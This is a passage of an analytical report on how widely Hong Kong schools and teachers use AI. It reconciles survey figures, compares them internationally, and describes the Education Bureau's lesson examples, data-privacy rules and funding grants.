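The highest figures all come from surveys in which a single use was enough for a person or an organisation to count as using AI. The figures for schools are lower because a school counts only if many of its teachers use AI or the school itself has taken some step.

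### How 60% and 91% can both be true

The two figures can both be accurate, because a school can be delaying AI while most of its teachers use free chatbots at home. In a hypothetical group of ten secondary schools with 50 teachers each, six schools have adopted AI, and 46 teachers in each of them use it. The other four are delaying, but 45 teachers in each use chatbots privately. The school-level rate is 60%, while the individual rate is 91.2%, or 456 of 500 teachers.

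In this example the school's decision barely changes how many teachers use AI, but it may change which products they use, who pays for them and whether any rules protect pupils' data. The individual rate is needed to find out whether teachers use AI to help with their worksheets, while the school-level rate is more useful for deciding which schools need money or advice.

One of the delaying schools could answer the Bureau's question either way. With 45 of its 50 teachers using AI, the school is far above the halfway mark, and a head who knew this would answer yes. A head who thought only of software provided by the school, or who did not know what teachers did at home, would answer no. The same school could therefore be counted as using AI in the government's survey and as not using it in EdUHK's.

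### Where the figures still conflict

The surveys' different units do not fully explain why their figures differ. In the ten-school example, at least half of the teachers in every school use AI, so fully informed heads would have given the Bureau a rate of 100% rather than the 62% it found.

That result puts limits on the share of teachers who use AI. Suppose that all secondary schools have the same number of teachers. In the 70.2% of schools that passed the test, every teacher might use AI. In the other 29.8%, fewer than half do. The individual rate can then be no higher than

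0.702 × 100% + 0.298 × 50% = 85.1%

The lowest possible rate comes from assuming that exactly half of the teachers use AI in the schools that passed and none in the rest, which gives 35.1%. The same calculation for each level gives these ranges:

| Schools | Lowest possible share of teachers using AI | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 27% | 77% |
| Secondary | 35% | 85% |
| Both | 31% | 81% |

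The Federation's figure of nearly 80% is just within the limit, but the Foundation's 91% is above it, even for secondary schools. Differences in school size are unlikely to explain the gap, because secondary schools that passed the test would need to have nearly twice as many teachers, on average, as those that failed it. Timing doesn't explain it either, since the Foundation was still collecting answers when the Bureau sent out its questionnaire.

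Heads may have missed a lot of private use. This is plausible because the Internet Registration Corporation's survey found unauthorised tools, and teachers have little reason to tell heads that they used a chatbot to write a worksheet. Heads may also have counted only regular users, while the Foundation counted people who had tried AI once. Finally, the Foundation may have heard disproportionately from teachers who use AI. All three probably contributed, but the published results don't show how much each one did. It is therefore safer to say that between 80% and 90% of teachers have tried AI than to rely on either survey's exact number.

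The second conflict is that EdUHK's rate, about 60% according to Cheung, is no higher than the Bureau's 62% or 70%. It should be at least as high as both, because a school where half of the teachers use AI has surely begun using it in some sense, and so has a school that has used public money for AI-assisted teaching. It should probably be higher, because EdUHK asked about six months later.

The Bureau's near-complete count is the best outside check on the EdUHK figure. Compared with that count, 60% looks too low, at least if "using AI" means any organised use, even though the way schools came to take part in the EdUHK survey gave reason to fear it was too high. The gap between 60% and 62% is well within the margin of error for 163 randomly chosen schools, while the gap between 60% and 70% is slightly outside it.

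The figures could differ without any school having misreported. The Education University of Hong Kong studied generative AI, a narrower category than the AI tools in the Bureau's question. A school might also pay for a small trial from the Quality Education Fund and still describe itself as delaying because it has put off wider introduction. Schools may instead have overstated their AI use to the Bureau, but this would have to be fairly common to raise a true rate from well below 60% to 70%. On a broad definition, more than 60% of publicly funded schools were probably using AI by mid-2026.

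### Which survey to use for which question

The Bureau's survey is the best source on how many schools have widespread AI use among teachers, and on how many have plans, working groups or training. No other Hong Kong survey of schools has a response rate close to its own, and it is the only one of these surveys with separate published adoption rates for primary and secondary schools. Its figures should not be taken to describe private schools, which none of the surveys describes separately.

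The Foundation and the Federation asked about individual teachers, so their surveys are the ones to use for estimating how many teachers have tried AI. Of the surveys discussed here, only the Foundation's covers students. Its 95% figure comes mostly from teenagers, so it would be unwise to apply it to seven-year-olds.

EdUHK's survey is the most useful for understanding how schools see their own progress and why some are waiting. The Internet Registration Corporation's survey shows how often employers lack an AI policy, but it doesn't belong in any count of schools.

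None of the published adoption figures shows how often teachers use AI. Surveys of other workers suggest that counting only frequent users would give noticeably lower figures. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology found that 72.7% of people used AI at work daily or weekly. *AI Readiness in Workplace Survey 2025* (2025), from the Hong Kong Productivity Council, a public body that supports businesses, used a looser test and found that 88% of employees in the surveyed companies had already used AI tools in their day-to-day work. The two samples differ, so the looser test may not explain the whole 15-point gap. Still, a survey that asked Hong Kong teachers about weekly use would probably produce a figure well below 91%.

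### Whether any two surveys show a trend

The Federation's figure of nearly 80% in May 2025 and the Foundation's 91% later that year are not strictly comparable, because different organisations ran the surveys and the Foundation's respondents came mostly from secondary schools. They are still the easiest pair to compare, since both are rates for individual teachers and use similar thresholds.

That difference alone could produce much of the increase. Suppose 92% of secondary teachers and 75% of primary teachers use AI throughout the year. A sample split evenly between the two levels would give 83.5%, while one with nine secondary teachers for every primary teacher would give 90.3%. Teachers' use of AI very probably did rise in 2025, but these two surveys cannot show by how much.

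Comparing other pairs of figures is more misleading. The Bureau's 62% and EdUHK's 60% don't show that AI use stalled or fell, because the two surveys applied different criteria to different groups of schools. The Productivity Council's 88% in September 2025 and the Internet Registration Corporation's 94% in June 2026 don't show a rise either. Both surveys covered about 800 employers, but the 88% is a share of employees and the 94% is a share of organisations.

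Measuring a trend requires the same body to ask a comparable group the same question again. Hong Kong's privacy watchdog has done something close to this outside the school system. In 2026 it checked 60 organisations and found that 57 of them, or 95%, used AI, up 15 points on similar earlier checks, according to The Standard's *Over 40pc of AI using organizations collect personal data through AI systems* (2026). If the earlier checks also covered 60 organisations and the watchdog picked them at random both times, the margin of error on the change would be about 11.5 points, so a 15-point rise would be only just distinguishable from chance.

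The Bureau is in the best position to do the same for schools, because its questionnaire already reaches nearly all the publicly funded ones. However, some of its questions will not give useful results if asked again. *2026/27 学年校本数字教育整体规划及相关教师培训* (2026), an Education Bureau circular to school heads, requires schools to include digital education in their development or annual plans for 2026/27. The share of schools with AI in their plans will therefore almost certainly jump, and the increase will mainly reflect compliance with this requirement.

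The question about whether at least half of a school's teachers use AI would be a better basis for comparison, since a school cannot meet that threshold just by rewriting a document. But it will become less informative as more schools pass, because a school where 50% of teachers use AI gives the same answer as one where all of them do. The Bureau could avoid this by asking each school roughly what share of its teachers use AI every week, and could keep the old question alongside for comparison with 2025.

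## How Hong Kong compares with other places

According to a photo caption in Cheung's article, Kong thinks AI adoption in Hong Kong's schools is strong by global standards, but the caption names no other country. "Strong" could mean above the average for rich countries or close to the leaders, and the claim could be about schools or teachers.

### The main international survey

The largest international survey of teachers is the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *What is TALIS?*, more than 50 countries and territories took part in 2024, including Singapore, Shanghai, South Korea and the United States. Hong Kong is not listed in the OECD's *Participation summary for all cycles*, so it has no TALIS results from any year. England took part in the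 past but not in 2024.

In each place, the organisers chose schools at random and then teachers at random from those schools, according to the OECD's *Technical notes on sampling, participation rates and adjudication*. A typical sample has about 4,000 teachers from 200 schools. If teachers at the same school give slightly similar answers (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the margin of error for one country is about 2.5 percentage points.

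TALIS asked teachers whether they used AI in their teaching or to help students learn. The main results are for lower secondary teachers and their use of AI in the year before the survey. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* defines AI to include speech recognition, image recognition and software that analyses students' results, as well as chatbots. In the table, New Zealand's figure comes from School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries*. Shanghai's comes from Shanghai Normal University's *SHNU International and Comparative Education Research Institute Releases Shanghai TALIS Survey* (2025).

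| Place | Lower secondary teachers who had used AI in the past year, 2024 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About 75% |
| Singapore | About 75% |
| New Zealand | 69% |
| Shanghai | 53.3% |
| OECD average | About 36% |
| France, Japan | Under 20% each |

The OECD advises caution with New Zealand's results because the teachers who did not reply may differ from those who did.

Singapore's figure may partly reflect its national platform, which has AI features that recommend exercises, give feedback on short answers and guide students with questions. A teacher who used only these features would count as an AI user in TALIS, even without using a chatbot. In *Singapore Teachers Embrace Digital Technologies and Benefit from Strong Professional Development* (2025), Singapore's Ministry of Education described its teachers as quick to adopt AI.

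### Why 60% cannot be compared with 36%

EdUHK's 60% is a share of schools and the OECD average of 36% is a share of teachers, so the two figures don't show that Hong Kong is far ahead. If one teacher using AI were enough for a school to count, the average OECD country would probably have scored well above 60% in 2024, and Hong Kong would seem to be behind.

The Education Bureau's survey offers a better comparison, because its question about teachers was close to the TALIS wording. If school heads judged correctly, between 35% and 85% of secondary teachers in publicly funded schools used AI in late 2025. The OECD average for 2024 is at the very bottom of that range, so the share in Hong Kong had almost certainly passed it. Singapore's 75% is inside the range, so the survey can't show whether Hong Kong had reached Singapore's 2024 level.

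Passing a 2024 average in late 2025 is not very impressive, because AI use grew quickly almost everywhere researchers measured it. In England, the share of teachers who said they never used AI fell from 41% in April 2024 to 16% about a year later, according to the Sutton Trust's *Artificial advantage* (2025). In the United States, the share of teachers who used it at least "a little" rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (2026).

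If the OECD average rose by the same 25 to 29 points, it would have been between 61% and 65% in 2025. The estimate that 80% to 90% of Hong Kong teachers have tried AI would still be higher, but the gap would be roughly half the gap with the 2024 average. This adjustment is rough because England and the United States may not be typical of the OECD.

### More recent surveys of teachers

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 avoid most of the timing problem, but their wording varies a great deal, and this affects the results. In the Sutton Trust's 2025 survey of teachers in England, 16% described themselves as never using AI, leaving 84% who did not, but only 62% of the same teachers had used it in the previous month. Hong Kong has no past-month figure, so its 91% should be compared with the 84%.

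Two American surveys show a similar gap. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). This is 24 points above the 61% Langreo reported for 2025. Hong Kong's teachers are either about level with American teachers or well ahead of them, depending on which American survey we use.

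Peters reports in *State of the Nation* that the National Education Union, a British teachers' union, found that 76% of teachers used AI for day-to-day work, up from 53% a year earlier. The Hong Kong Federation of Education Workers' figure of nearly 80% dates from about the same time as the 53% figure. The Federation's definition of AI use was looser, however, so the difference of about 27 points probably exaggerates Hong Kong's lead.

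In New Zealand, 15% of the teachers and 7% of the school leaders in a government review did not use AI, according to the Education Review Office's *Ready or not*, published in July 2026. The share of teachers who did use it, 85%, is close to the middle of the estimate for Hong Kong.

South Korea's figure is lower, but the question was narrower. The country's curriculum institute surveyed 1,659 teachers and found that 62.9% used generative AI in classes and assessments, according to Financial News' *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI* (2026). The closest Hong Kong figure is the 57% of teachers who told Our Hong Kong Foundation that they used AI for teaching support. Hong Kong is not ahead on that comparison, although the Foundation collected its answers in 2025 and the Korean institute published its results in September 2026.

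Most of the Foundation's respondents came from secondary schools, which also raises Hong Kong's figure relative to places that surveyed teachers at every level. The Korean rate was 70.5% in high schools, and TALIS found that AI use in Australia was 19 percentage points lower among primary teachers than among lower secondary teachers.

### The mainland Chinese report

In May 2026 a resource centre under China's Ministry of Education reported that 92.3% of teachers were inclined to use AI in classroom teaching, according to *人工智能时代教师的“育人”价值更加珍贵* (2026), from 央视网, the state broadcaster's website. This figure measures teachers' attitudes rather than their use of AI, so its closeness to the 91% of Hong Kong teachers who had used AI is a coincidence. Of the mainland teachers, 86% worried that students who relied too heavily on AI would become less able to think for themselves.

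The best mainland source on actual use is an assessment of 530,000 primary and secondary teachers in 19 provincial-level regions, which Zou (2026) reported the same month in *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid*. Only 3.41% of the teachers had never used AI tools, so 96.6% had, which is higher than any published figure for Hong Kong teachers. Two of the assessment's other percentages exactly match those in the broadcaster's account, so both articles probably draw on the same research.

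Even 530,000 teachers may not be typical of the whole country. The mainland figure is also partly due to software that teachers already had. AI tools built into teaching platforms were the most popular kind, used by 82.68% of teachers, whereas most teachers in the Hong Kong Federation's survey used general chatbots.

The mainland report also includes data on how often teachers used AI, which the Hong Kong surveys lack. Only 14.77% of the teachers used AI every day, and fewer than 20% used it throughout the teaching process. If Hong Kong is similar, its high rates of ever having used AI include many occasional users.

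The table puts the surveys of teachers together:

| Place and survey | Date | What counts as use | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, 19 regions | Released May 2026 | Has used AI tools | 96.6% |
| Hong Kong, Our Hong Kong Foundation | July–December 2025 | Has used AI tools in teaching or learning activities | Over 91% |
| New Zealand, Education Review Office | Published July 2026 | Uses AI for work | 85% |
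| United States, Center for Democracy & Technology | 2024–25 school year | Used AI during the school year | 85% |
| England, Sutton Trust | 2025 | Did not answer "never" | 84% |
| Hong Kong, Federation of Education Workers | Released May 2025 | Has used AI to assist teaching | Nearly 80% |
| United Kingdom, National Education Union | 2026 | Uses AI for day-to-day work | 76% |
| South Korea, curriculum institute | Published September 2026 | Uses generative AI in classes and assessments | 62.9% |
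| England, Sutton Trust | 2025 | Used AI in the past month | 62% |
| United States, EdWeek Research Center | 2025 | Uses AI "a little", "some" or "a lot" | 61% |

The first five rows are the fairest comparison because their criteria for AI use are all easy to meet. Hong Kong ranks second among them, but the next three places are within about seven percentage points of it. Self-selection alone could have raised the Foundation's figure by that much.

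### Formal adoption by schools

Only 2% of schools in England have a formal AI strategy, although teachers use AI widely, according to Hale (2026) in *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies*.

The 2% is not comparable with EdUHK's 60% either, because a school can start using AI without writing a strategy. The 2% also depends heavily on what counts as a strategy. A year earlier, the Sutton Trust found that 9% of state schools and 27% of private schools in England had a clear school-wide strategy for how staff should use AI. English schools are unlikely to have abandoned their strategies since then, so the later study probably defined a strategy more strictly.

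The Bureau's survey has closer equivalents elsewhere. About 40% of Hong Kong's publicly funded primary schools and 50% of the secondary schools had written AI-assisted teaching into a school plan by late 2025. Both shares are far above either English figure for state schools, although mentioning AI-assisted teaching in an annual plan is a much smaller commitment than having a strategy.

More than half of the Hong Kong schools also had a working group on AI in teaching. In England, 57% of state schools had nobody clearly responsible for monitoring how the school used AI, so at most 43% had someone. A working group may not monitor anything, but both figures count schools that have given somebody the job of dealing with AI, and Hong Kong is somewhat ahead.

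Hong Kong is also probably at least level with the United States in training teachers on AI, and may be ahead of England. In close to half of Hong Kong's publicly funded schools, all the teaching staff had taken part in AI training. If those schools are of average size, close to half of all teachers have had some training, not counting any at the remaining schools. About half of American teachers had received training or information about AI from someone at their school. In England's state schools, 21% of teachers had received formal AI training by 2025 and 45% had received informal training. Many teachers in England still reported no training from their school in June 2026 (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*).

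Half of American schools had no AI policy, according to *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Bureau published no figure on rules for using AI, so it is unclear whether a larger share of Hong Kong's schools have a policy.

Only 10% of state secondary schools in England teach pupils how to use AI in subject teaching, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready*. Hong Kong's AI lessons are not comparable, because they are about the technology itself.

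### How far the claim holds

If the claim means that Hong Kong is above the international average, it is probably right. Its teachers' use of AI is almost certainly above the 2024 OECD average, and probably still above average even allowing generously for growth elsewhere. Its schools also seem more organised about AI than England's.

The stronger claim, that Hong Kong is among the world leaders, has much less support. Reported use is higher in mainland China and, on comparable measures, similar in New Zealand and the United States. About three-quarters of Singapore's teachers were already using AI in 2024. According to Constantin, the AI Index found that adoption was fastest outside the West, so Hong Kong could be ahead of England and still be ordinary for its region.

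The 60% figure provides none of this support, because none of these foreign surveys sorted schools into exploring, begun and delaying, so there is no foreign rate to compare it with. Hong Kong could find out how its teachers compare by asking a random sample of them the TALIS question. The OECD offered a shortened version of TALIS in 2026, and Qatar and Ukraine took part.

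## What schools use AI for in lessons and in the office

In its late-2025 survey, the Education Bureau found that teachers used AI to prepare materials, plan how to teach them, write test questions, mark work and give feedback. The bureau did not publish how common each use was.

The only sources of more detail are the Bureau's lesson examples and individual schools' accounts of their work. The Bureau's examples are suggestions, so they show what it would like teachers to do. The schools that talk publicly about AI are mostly enthusiasts.

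### A chemistry lesson, step by step

In June 2026 the Bureau published *在學習領域／科目應用人工智能的學與教舉隅*, a collection of lesson examples with 26 entries on subjects from Putonghua to physical education. Each entry lists activities alongside cautions for the teacher.

The chemistry example, for the last three years of secondary school, covers the shapes of molecules. To predict a shape, pupils have to count the lone pairs, which are pairs of electrons that do not form a bond. A lone pair on the central atom pushes the bonds away and can bend the molecule. The shape helps determine whether the molecule is polar, meaning one side is slightly negative and the other slightly positive.

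The lesson runs as follows:

1. The teacher names a few molecules, such as sulphur dioxide (SO₂) and phosphine (PH₃). Pupils predict their structures and shapes and draw them, without using AI.
2. In groups, pupils discuss whether each molecule is polar.
3. Pupils upload their drawings and written explanations to a generative AI tool. They tell it to point out possible types of error and ways to check for them, but not to give the correct answer. The teacher can build the same limits into the tool beforehand.
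4. The groups discuss the feedback and compare it with a simulation program, such as one from PhET, a free collection of science simulations.
5. Pupils correct their drawings and explanations, and hand in the versions from before and after.

Suppose a pupil draws sulphur dioxide as a straight line, with one oxygen atom on each side of the sulphur. In that shape, the pulls of the two oxygen atoms would cancel out, so the pupil concludes that the molecule is not polar. The Bureau's limits allow the tool to suggest counting the lone pairs on the sulphur atom again, but not to supply a corrected diagram. The pupil finds the missing pair, redraws the molecule with a bend and sees that it is polar.

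The tool can also be wrong. It might misread a faint pencil line, or describe phosphine as flat when it is a low pyramid. The simulation in step 4 is a useful check because it does not use a language model, so it is unlikely to make the same mistake. A second chatbot would be a weaker check, since both could have learned the same error.

Most of the Bureau's cautions for this lesson are meant to protect pupils' own thinking. Teachers should make sure pupils know the basic chemistry before they turn to AI, and should keep time for class discussion. They should forbid copying, and can ask pupils to note on their work how they used the tool's hints. They should also review the tool's feedback, which is demanding because if 30 pupils each upload three drawings, the tool produces 90 sets of comments within a few minutes. A teacher could test the tool before the lesson and read a sample of the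 comments during it.

The limits in step 3 apply only to the tool the class is using, so a pupil with a phone can ask another chatbot for the full answer. The drawing from step 1 is the better safeguard because it gives the teacher a record of what each pupil understood before anybody used AI.

### Other lessons in the collection

Younger pupils get less freedom. In an example primary science lesson on the solar system, for pupils aged about ten, the teacher asks what a planet would need for people to live there. Pupils suggest conditions like oxygen, water and a suitable temperature. The teacher, not the pupils, types these into an AI tool, which returns a list with simple explanations. The class discusses the list, votes for five or six conditions and says whether it agrees with the explanations.

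Each group then chooses two planets other than Earth and asks the tool about them. Pupils may ask only for facts, such as whether a planet has a solid surface, and must decide for themselves whether people could live there. The teacher can cap the number of questions. The Bureau tells teachers to try the tool first and look for answers that are wrong or too simple. It also warns them not to use AI for its own sake, because experiments and observation should remain the core of primary science.

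In a junior secondary Chinese history example, the teacher uses an AI tool and course materials to create a virtual historical figure, such as Emperor Taizong of the Tang dynasty. Groups of pupils question the "emperor" about the achievements of his reign, then compare the replies with historical documents and artefacts. This may hold pupils' attention better than a textbook, but some replies are harder to check than the chemistry feedback. If the chatbot invents the emperor's private reasons for a decision, for example, there may be no source to check them against. The Bureau tells teachers to vet the figure's replies strictly and to lead any teaching about values themselves.

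In the computing example, the teacher uses AI more than the pupils do. Before class, the teacher uses it to write programming tasks at several levels of difficulty. After pupils submit their programs, the tool traces the code and suggests corrections. The teacher checks these, adapts them to the class and goes through them in the next lesson, where pupils also look for the tool's mistakes. One typical mistake is testing too few extreme cases. For example, a program that averages test scores may work for a class of 30 but crash if the class has no pupils. The Bureau says teachers should not hand over marking to AI or use its analysis as the final grade.

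In a simpler example, primary pupils with dyslexia or weak control of their hands dictate a composition, AI software turns their speech into text, and they check the result. The software also helps them find words. Handwriting makes it hard for these pupils to show what they can do, so removing it gives the teacher a better view of their ideas. Dictation would not suit a composition meant to practise handwriting or spelling.

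### What named schools and teachers describe

Some schools were already using AI in similar ways. Pupils at the Chinese Foundation Secondary School, a Direct Subsidy Scheme school, used AI in science lessons to analyse the death of leukaemia cells, according to Ming Pao's *初中科學教師允用「GenAI」 批改須人工審核* (2025). The principal, 何廸信, said that AI helped pupils take their learning further on their own. He also chaired the official committee on science education, so his school is unlikely to be typical.

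According to the same article, the science curriculum framework that the Bureau had just finalised allows teachers to use AI to pick out the main ideas and reasoning steps in pupils' answers, provided that a person reviews the marking. Pupils may use AI only to improve their wording in some tasks, and only to gather information and think of ideas in others.

At Ho Lap College, an aided secondary school, teachers use AI to support pupils who study citizenship subjects in English. It helps pupils break down difficult terms and understand English sentences, according to *創新者先行 帶動學校 AI 實踐* (董志豪, 2026). Teachers also use it to make worksheets at several levels, diagrams that help pupils organise their ideas, and short videos to watch before class. 董志豪, who coordinates moral and civic education at the school, believes pupils now prepare better and participate more in lessons, but he gives no measurements.

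His account of how the school introduced AI is more useful to other schools. The school began with a few "seed teachers", chosen because they were willing to experiment and their colleagues trusted them, not for their technical skill. It gave them training, technical support and time to plan lessons together, then opened some of their lessons to all its teachers and to other schools. He thinks most teachers do not oppose AI but want to see results and clear procedures first. The same may be true of some of the schools that EdUHK counted as delaying, although those schools gave shortages of staff and money as their reasons.

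The University of Hong Kong has published short interviews with six teachers in *教育工作者指南*, a guide for educators. Four of them work at one school, the YMCA of Hong Kong Christian College, and they do not agree on how far AI should go:

- Tommy Kwan, who coordinates science and technology education, uses it to write questions at different levels of difficulty.
- Jocelyn Gagnon, who teaches English, wants pupils to start their work from scratch and use AI only to refine it.
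- Paul Williams, who teaches humanities, considers it a limited tool for review rather than for learning, and worries about its effect on pupils' skills.
- Peter Chan, who teaches computing, has tried it in class and thinks that pupils should learn to use it even if it one day replaces teachers.

Marcus Papa, of St. Margaret's Co-educational English Secondary and Primary School, uses AI to help him design lessons and has noticed pupils using it to organise their work. Chan Wai Lok, who teaches languages at Kit Sam Lam Bing Yim Secondary School, argues that how people use AI matters more than which tool they choose, and that using it well requires pupils to think more.

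Six teachers are too few to show what is common, but their accounts are consistent with the Bureau's survey, in which preparing materials was one of the reported uses. Using AI to help with a worksheet is also less risky than letting pupils use it directly, because the teacher can correct the worksheet before anyone else sees it.

Schools also use products made for particular subjects. Several of the platforms that the Bureau supports with public money teach English, and one assesses pupils' listening, speaking, reading and writing. EdUHK is piloting EASE, a mathematics platform that marks answers and adapts practice to each pupil, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong-developed AI platform improves student academic performance* (2026).

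Using many products leaves schools with records that do not connect. The Hong Kong Future Economy Institute found no common data format among the platforms in the schools it visited. A pupil's essay feedback may be in one system and their speaking practice in another, so a teacher checking whether the pupil keeps making the same grammar mistake has to search both.

### The AI Assistant for science teachers

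The Bureau is piloting an "AI Assistant" that helps science teachers write lesson plans, prepare lessons, and design assignments and test questions. Hong Kong Education City will extend it to other subjects and is also setting up the language model for Hong Kong schools. Teachers will be able to use a single login to create materials on the company's platform and share them with one another.

A chemistry teacher might ask the assistant for a lesson on molecular shapes with three levels of questions, which a general chatbot can already produce. A local model's materials should fit the Hong Kong curriculum better, leaving teachers less to correct. The Education Bureau's Blueprint gives no results from the pilot, so it provides no evidence that the assistant does this better than ChatGPT. A shared tool can also spread the same mistake, for example about phosphine, to many schools at once, especially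 if teachers share the materials.

The assistant is separate from the "AI for Science Education" programme, which the Bureau also describes as a pilot. That programme pays for schools to train their junior secondary science teachers and try out AI in lessons.

### The rules on data, accuracy, age and responsibility

The Bureau published its Guide to Using AI in Teaching as a supplement to the Blueprint. The guide's rules apply to teachers of every subject, and the chemistry lesson is an example of them in practice.

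The Bureau tells teachers to remove anything that identifies a pupil before they upload work to an AI platform for marking. Teachers must also follow the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance and review the tool's default privacy settings. In the chemistry lesson, pupils upload their own work, so the teacher would have to tell them to photograph only the drawing, without the name and class number at the top of the page. If pupils log in with their own accounts, the company that runs the tool may still be able to link the drawing to them. An account that belongs to the school would reduce this risk.

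This rule is harder to follow in physical education. In the Bureau's long-jump example, primary pupils upload videos of their jumps to a chatbot that comments on their technique. The cautions for that lesson do not mention privacy. But in the AI literacy framework it published with the Blueprint, the Bureau tells pupils never to upload unedited front-facing photos of themselves to AI platforms. A teacher could largely avoid the conflict by blurring faces and filming from the side, which is also a better angle for judging a jump.

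Teachers have to check AI-generated content for accuracy against several sources, and must never adopt AI-generated marks or feedback without using their own judgement. The Bureau also asks them to consider how feedback will make a pupil feel, because a correct comment can still sound cold. Before the chemistry lesson, a teacher could test the tool by uploading one correct drawing of sulphur dioxide and one with a deliberate error. The tool should accept the correct drawing and find the error in the other without giving the answer. If it fails in any of these ways, the teacher can change the instructions or use only the simulation.

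Teachers should also remove any AI-generated material that touches on sensitive questions of national security, sovereignty or territorial disputes, and ask the school's management for advice. Such material could easily come up in history lessons. In one of the Bureau's history examples, senior pupils use AI to summarise the treaties that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century.

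The rules become looser as pupils get older. Children in the first years of primary school need only a first experience of AI and do not have to operate it themselves. Older primary pupils should in principle use generative AI only with guidance from a teacher or guardian, so the pupils in the solar system lesson could not do the same activity alone at home. Secondary pupils, such as the chemistry pupils, should gradually learn to use it on their own. Companies may also set a minimum age for their products, which a teacher would need to check separately.

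The Bureau holds pupils accountable for whatever they submit. It says schools should not set assignments that let pupils hand in AI output unchanged, and that teachers can use oral questions or reflective journals to check what a pupil understands. Some writing may be suitable only for supervised work in class. The chemistry lesson already meets most of these requirements, because pupils hand in two versions and may have to explain how they used the tool.

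The Bureau also warns that homework can be unfair if it depends on paid AI features or help from parents. Doing the chemistry lesson in class avoids this problem, but its extension activity could create it if the teacher sets the activity as homework. In that activity, pupils upload handwritten explanations of why some substances have higher boiling points than others.

Many teachers will have to apply these rules while still learning to use the tools. The Bureau suggests they aim to become proficient within a reasonable time, such as about two years.

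### Office work

Fewer teachers use AI for office work than for teaching, according to the Our Hong Kong Foundation survey reported in The Standard. The Bureau says in the Blueprint that some schools have begun experimenting with generative AI to draft documents and transcribe speech, but it does not name the schools or describe a case in detail.

If primary school teachers met to plan a museum visit, for example, the school might use AI to write the minutes and a letter to parents.

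| Stage | What the software does | What a person must check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | Nothing yet | The school has approved the tool, and everybody present knows about the recording |
| Transcript | Turns the recording into text | Names, dates, sums of money and any "not" that the software may have missed |
| Before drafting | Nothing | The text contains no private details about pupils or staff |
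| Minutes | Shortens the transcript and rewrites it in formal language | The meeting really took each decision in the draft |
| Letter to parents | Drafts a letter from the minutes | The date, cost and reply deadline are right, and the Chinese and English versions agree |
| Afterwards | Nothing | The school does not keep the recording longer than it needs to |

Transcribing meetings is harder in Hong Kong than in many other places. Teachers usually speak Cantonese at meetings, often with some English mixed in, while schools write minutes in standard Chinese, which has different vocabulary and grammar. The software therefore has to rephrase what people said as well as record it, and each change of wording could change the meaning.

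Privacy matters most when staff use a chatbot to turn a meeting transcript into a draft letter. If a teacher mentions at the meeting that a particular child has a nut allergy, that helps with planning lunch, but it does not belong in a chatbot or a letter to every family. Somebody has to remove it before the transcript goes into the chatbot, and deleting the name may not be enough if colleagues or parents could still recognise the child.

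Only someone who was at the meeting can reliably check AI-drafted minutes, because a language model may record a suggestion as a decision. "We could leave at nine" and "we will leave at nine" look much alike in a long transcript. When AI drafts a letter, the head or another senior member of staff approves it and is responsible for it, as if a colleague had written it.

These checks take up part of the time the software saves. If writing the minutes by hand takes 90 minutes and the software takes five, the school saves 85 minutes before any checking. Replaying the whole one-hour recording would reduce the saving to 25 minutes. Checking only the decisions, names and figures might take 20 minutes and leave a saving of 65. The teachers who told the Education University of Hong Kong that they expected AI to reduce their paperwork may well be right, but how much time they save depends on how carefully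 they check.

The university also named chatbots among the tools that schools need help to adopt. A school could, for example, use one to answer parents' questions about uniforms or term dates. Unlike the letter, the chatbot's replies would reach parents without anyone at the school reading them first. Staff would therefore have to choose the documents it uses and test it with common questions before launch, then read a sample of its replies once it is running. The Bureau similarly tells teachers to build and review the database for a classroom chatbot about classical Chinese poems before pupils use it. Questions about a particular child should go to a member of staff.

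The Bureau's Guide deals mainly with teaching, and the Bureau is still working with other departments on AI safety guidelines for schools. Meanwhile, schools can use *生成式人工智慧實用指南* (2026), a practical guide on CyberDefender, the Hong Kong police's cybersecurity website. It covers how to set rules on approved and restricted tools, anonymise data in internal documents, and recognise services that use generative AI. These services can be hard to recognise because companies have added AI features to ordinary office software. A clerk may send a confidential document to a language model just by pressing a "summarise" button.

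## The government's money, training rules and inspections

Schools that were delaying AI adoption told EdUHK that they lacked money, staff and people who understood the technology. The government's programme offers a lot of money and training but does much less for schools that are short of staff, and several of its conditions add to their staff's work.

### What each school receives

The Education Bureau has set aside HK$2 billion in the Quality Education Fund for digital education. About HK$500 million of this pays for a one-off grant of HK$500,000 to each publicly funded school, whatever its size. Under rules the bureau set out in December 2025, schools have until 31 August 2028 to spend the grant.

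The grant comes to about HK$167,000 a year over the three school years from 2025/26 to 2027/28. But the Bureau planned to pay it by 30 June 2026, near the end of the first year. A school that spends it at a steady rate from July 2026 has about HK$230,000 a year, or HK$19,000 a month.

For a secondary school of average size, with about 680 pupils, that is roughly HK$340 per pupil per year. A special school with 150 pupils gets more than four times as much per pupil. If the secondary school buys a subscription for each of its 50 teachers at an assumed price of HK$200 a month, it spends HK$120,000 a year. That leaves HK$110,000, or about HK$160 per pupil, for everything the pupils use.

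Schools can draw on other public money. The Quality Education Fund gives them vouchers for 22 learning products that it paid to develop, and covers the subscriptions for three years. The Education Bureau has also raised the total a school can request from another of the fund's schemes to HK$3 million for 2026/27 to 2028/29, up from HK$2 million. That scheme funds a school's own curriculum projects and help for pupils, so schools have to weigh AI against other plans.

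Of the reasons for delay, the programme therefore best addresses lack of funding, at least until 2028. Subscriptions will still cost money after that, and the Education Bureau has not promised a second grant. The remaining HK$1.5 billion would pay for about three more rounds of the same size. The Bureau's Blueprint reserves this money for digital education in the coming years but does not say how it will be divided.

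Chief Executive John Lee's 2026 Policy Address, on 16 September, dealt with AI mainly outside schools. According to the government's news service, he promised more than 200 training courses and activities for the general public by early 2028, and wider use of AI in sectors including finance, health care and tourism. The measure closest to schools was a plan to strengthen protection for under-age users.

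### Whether the grant can pay for staff

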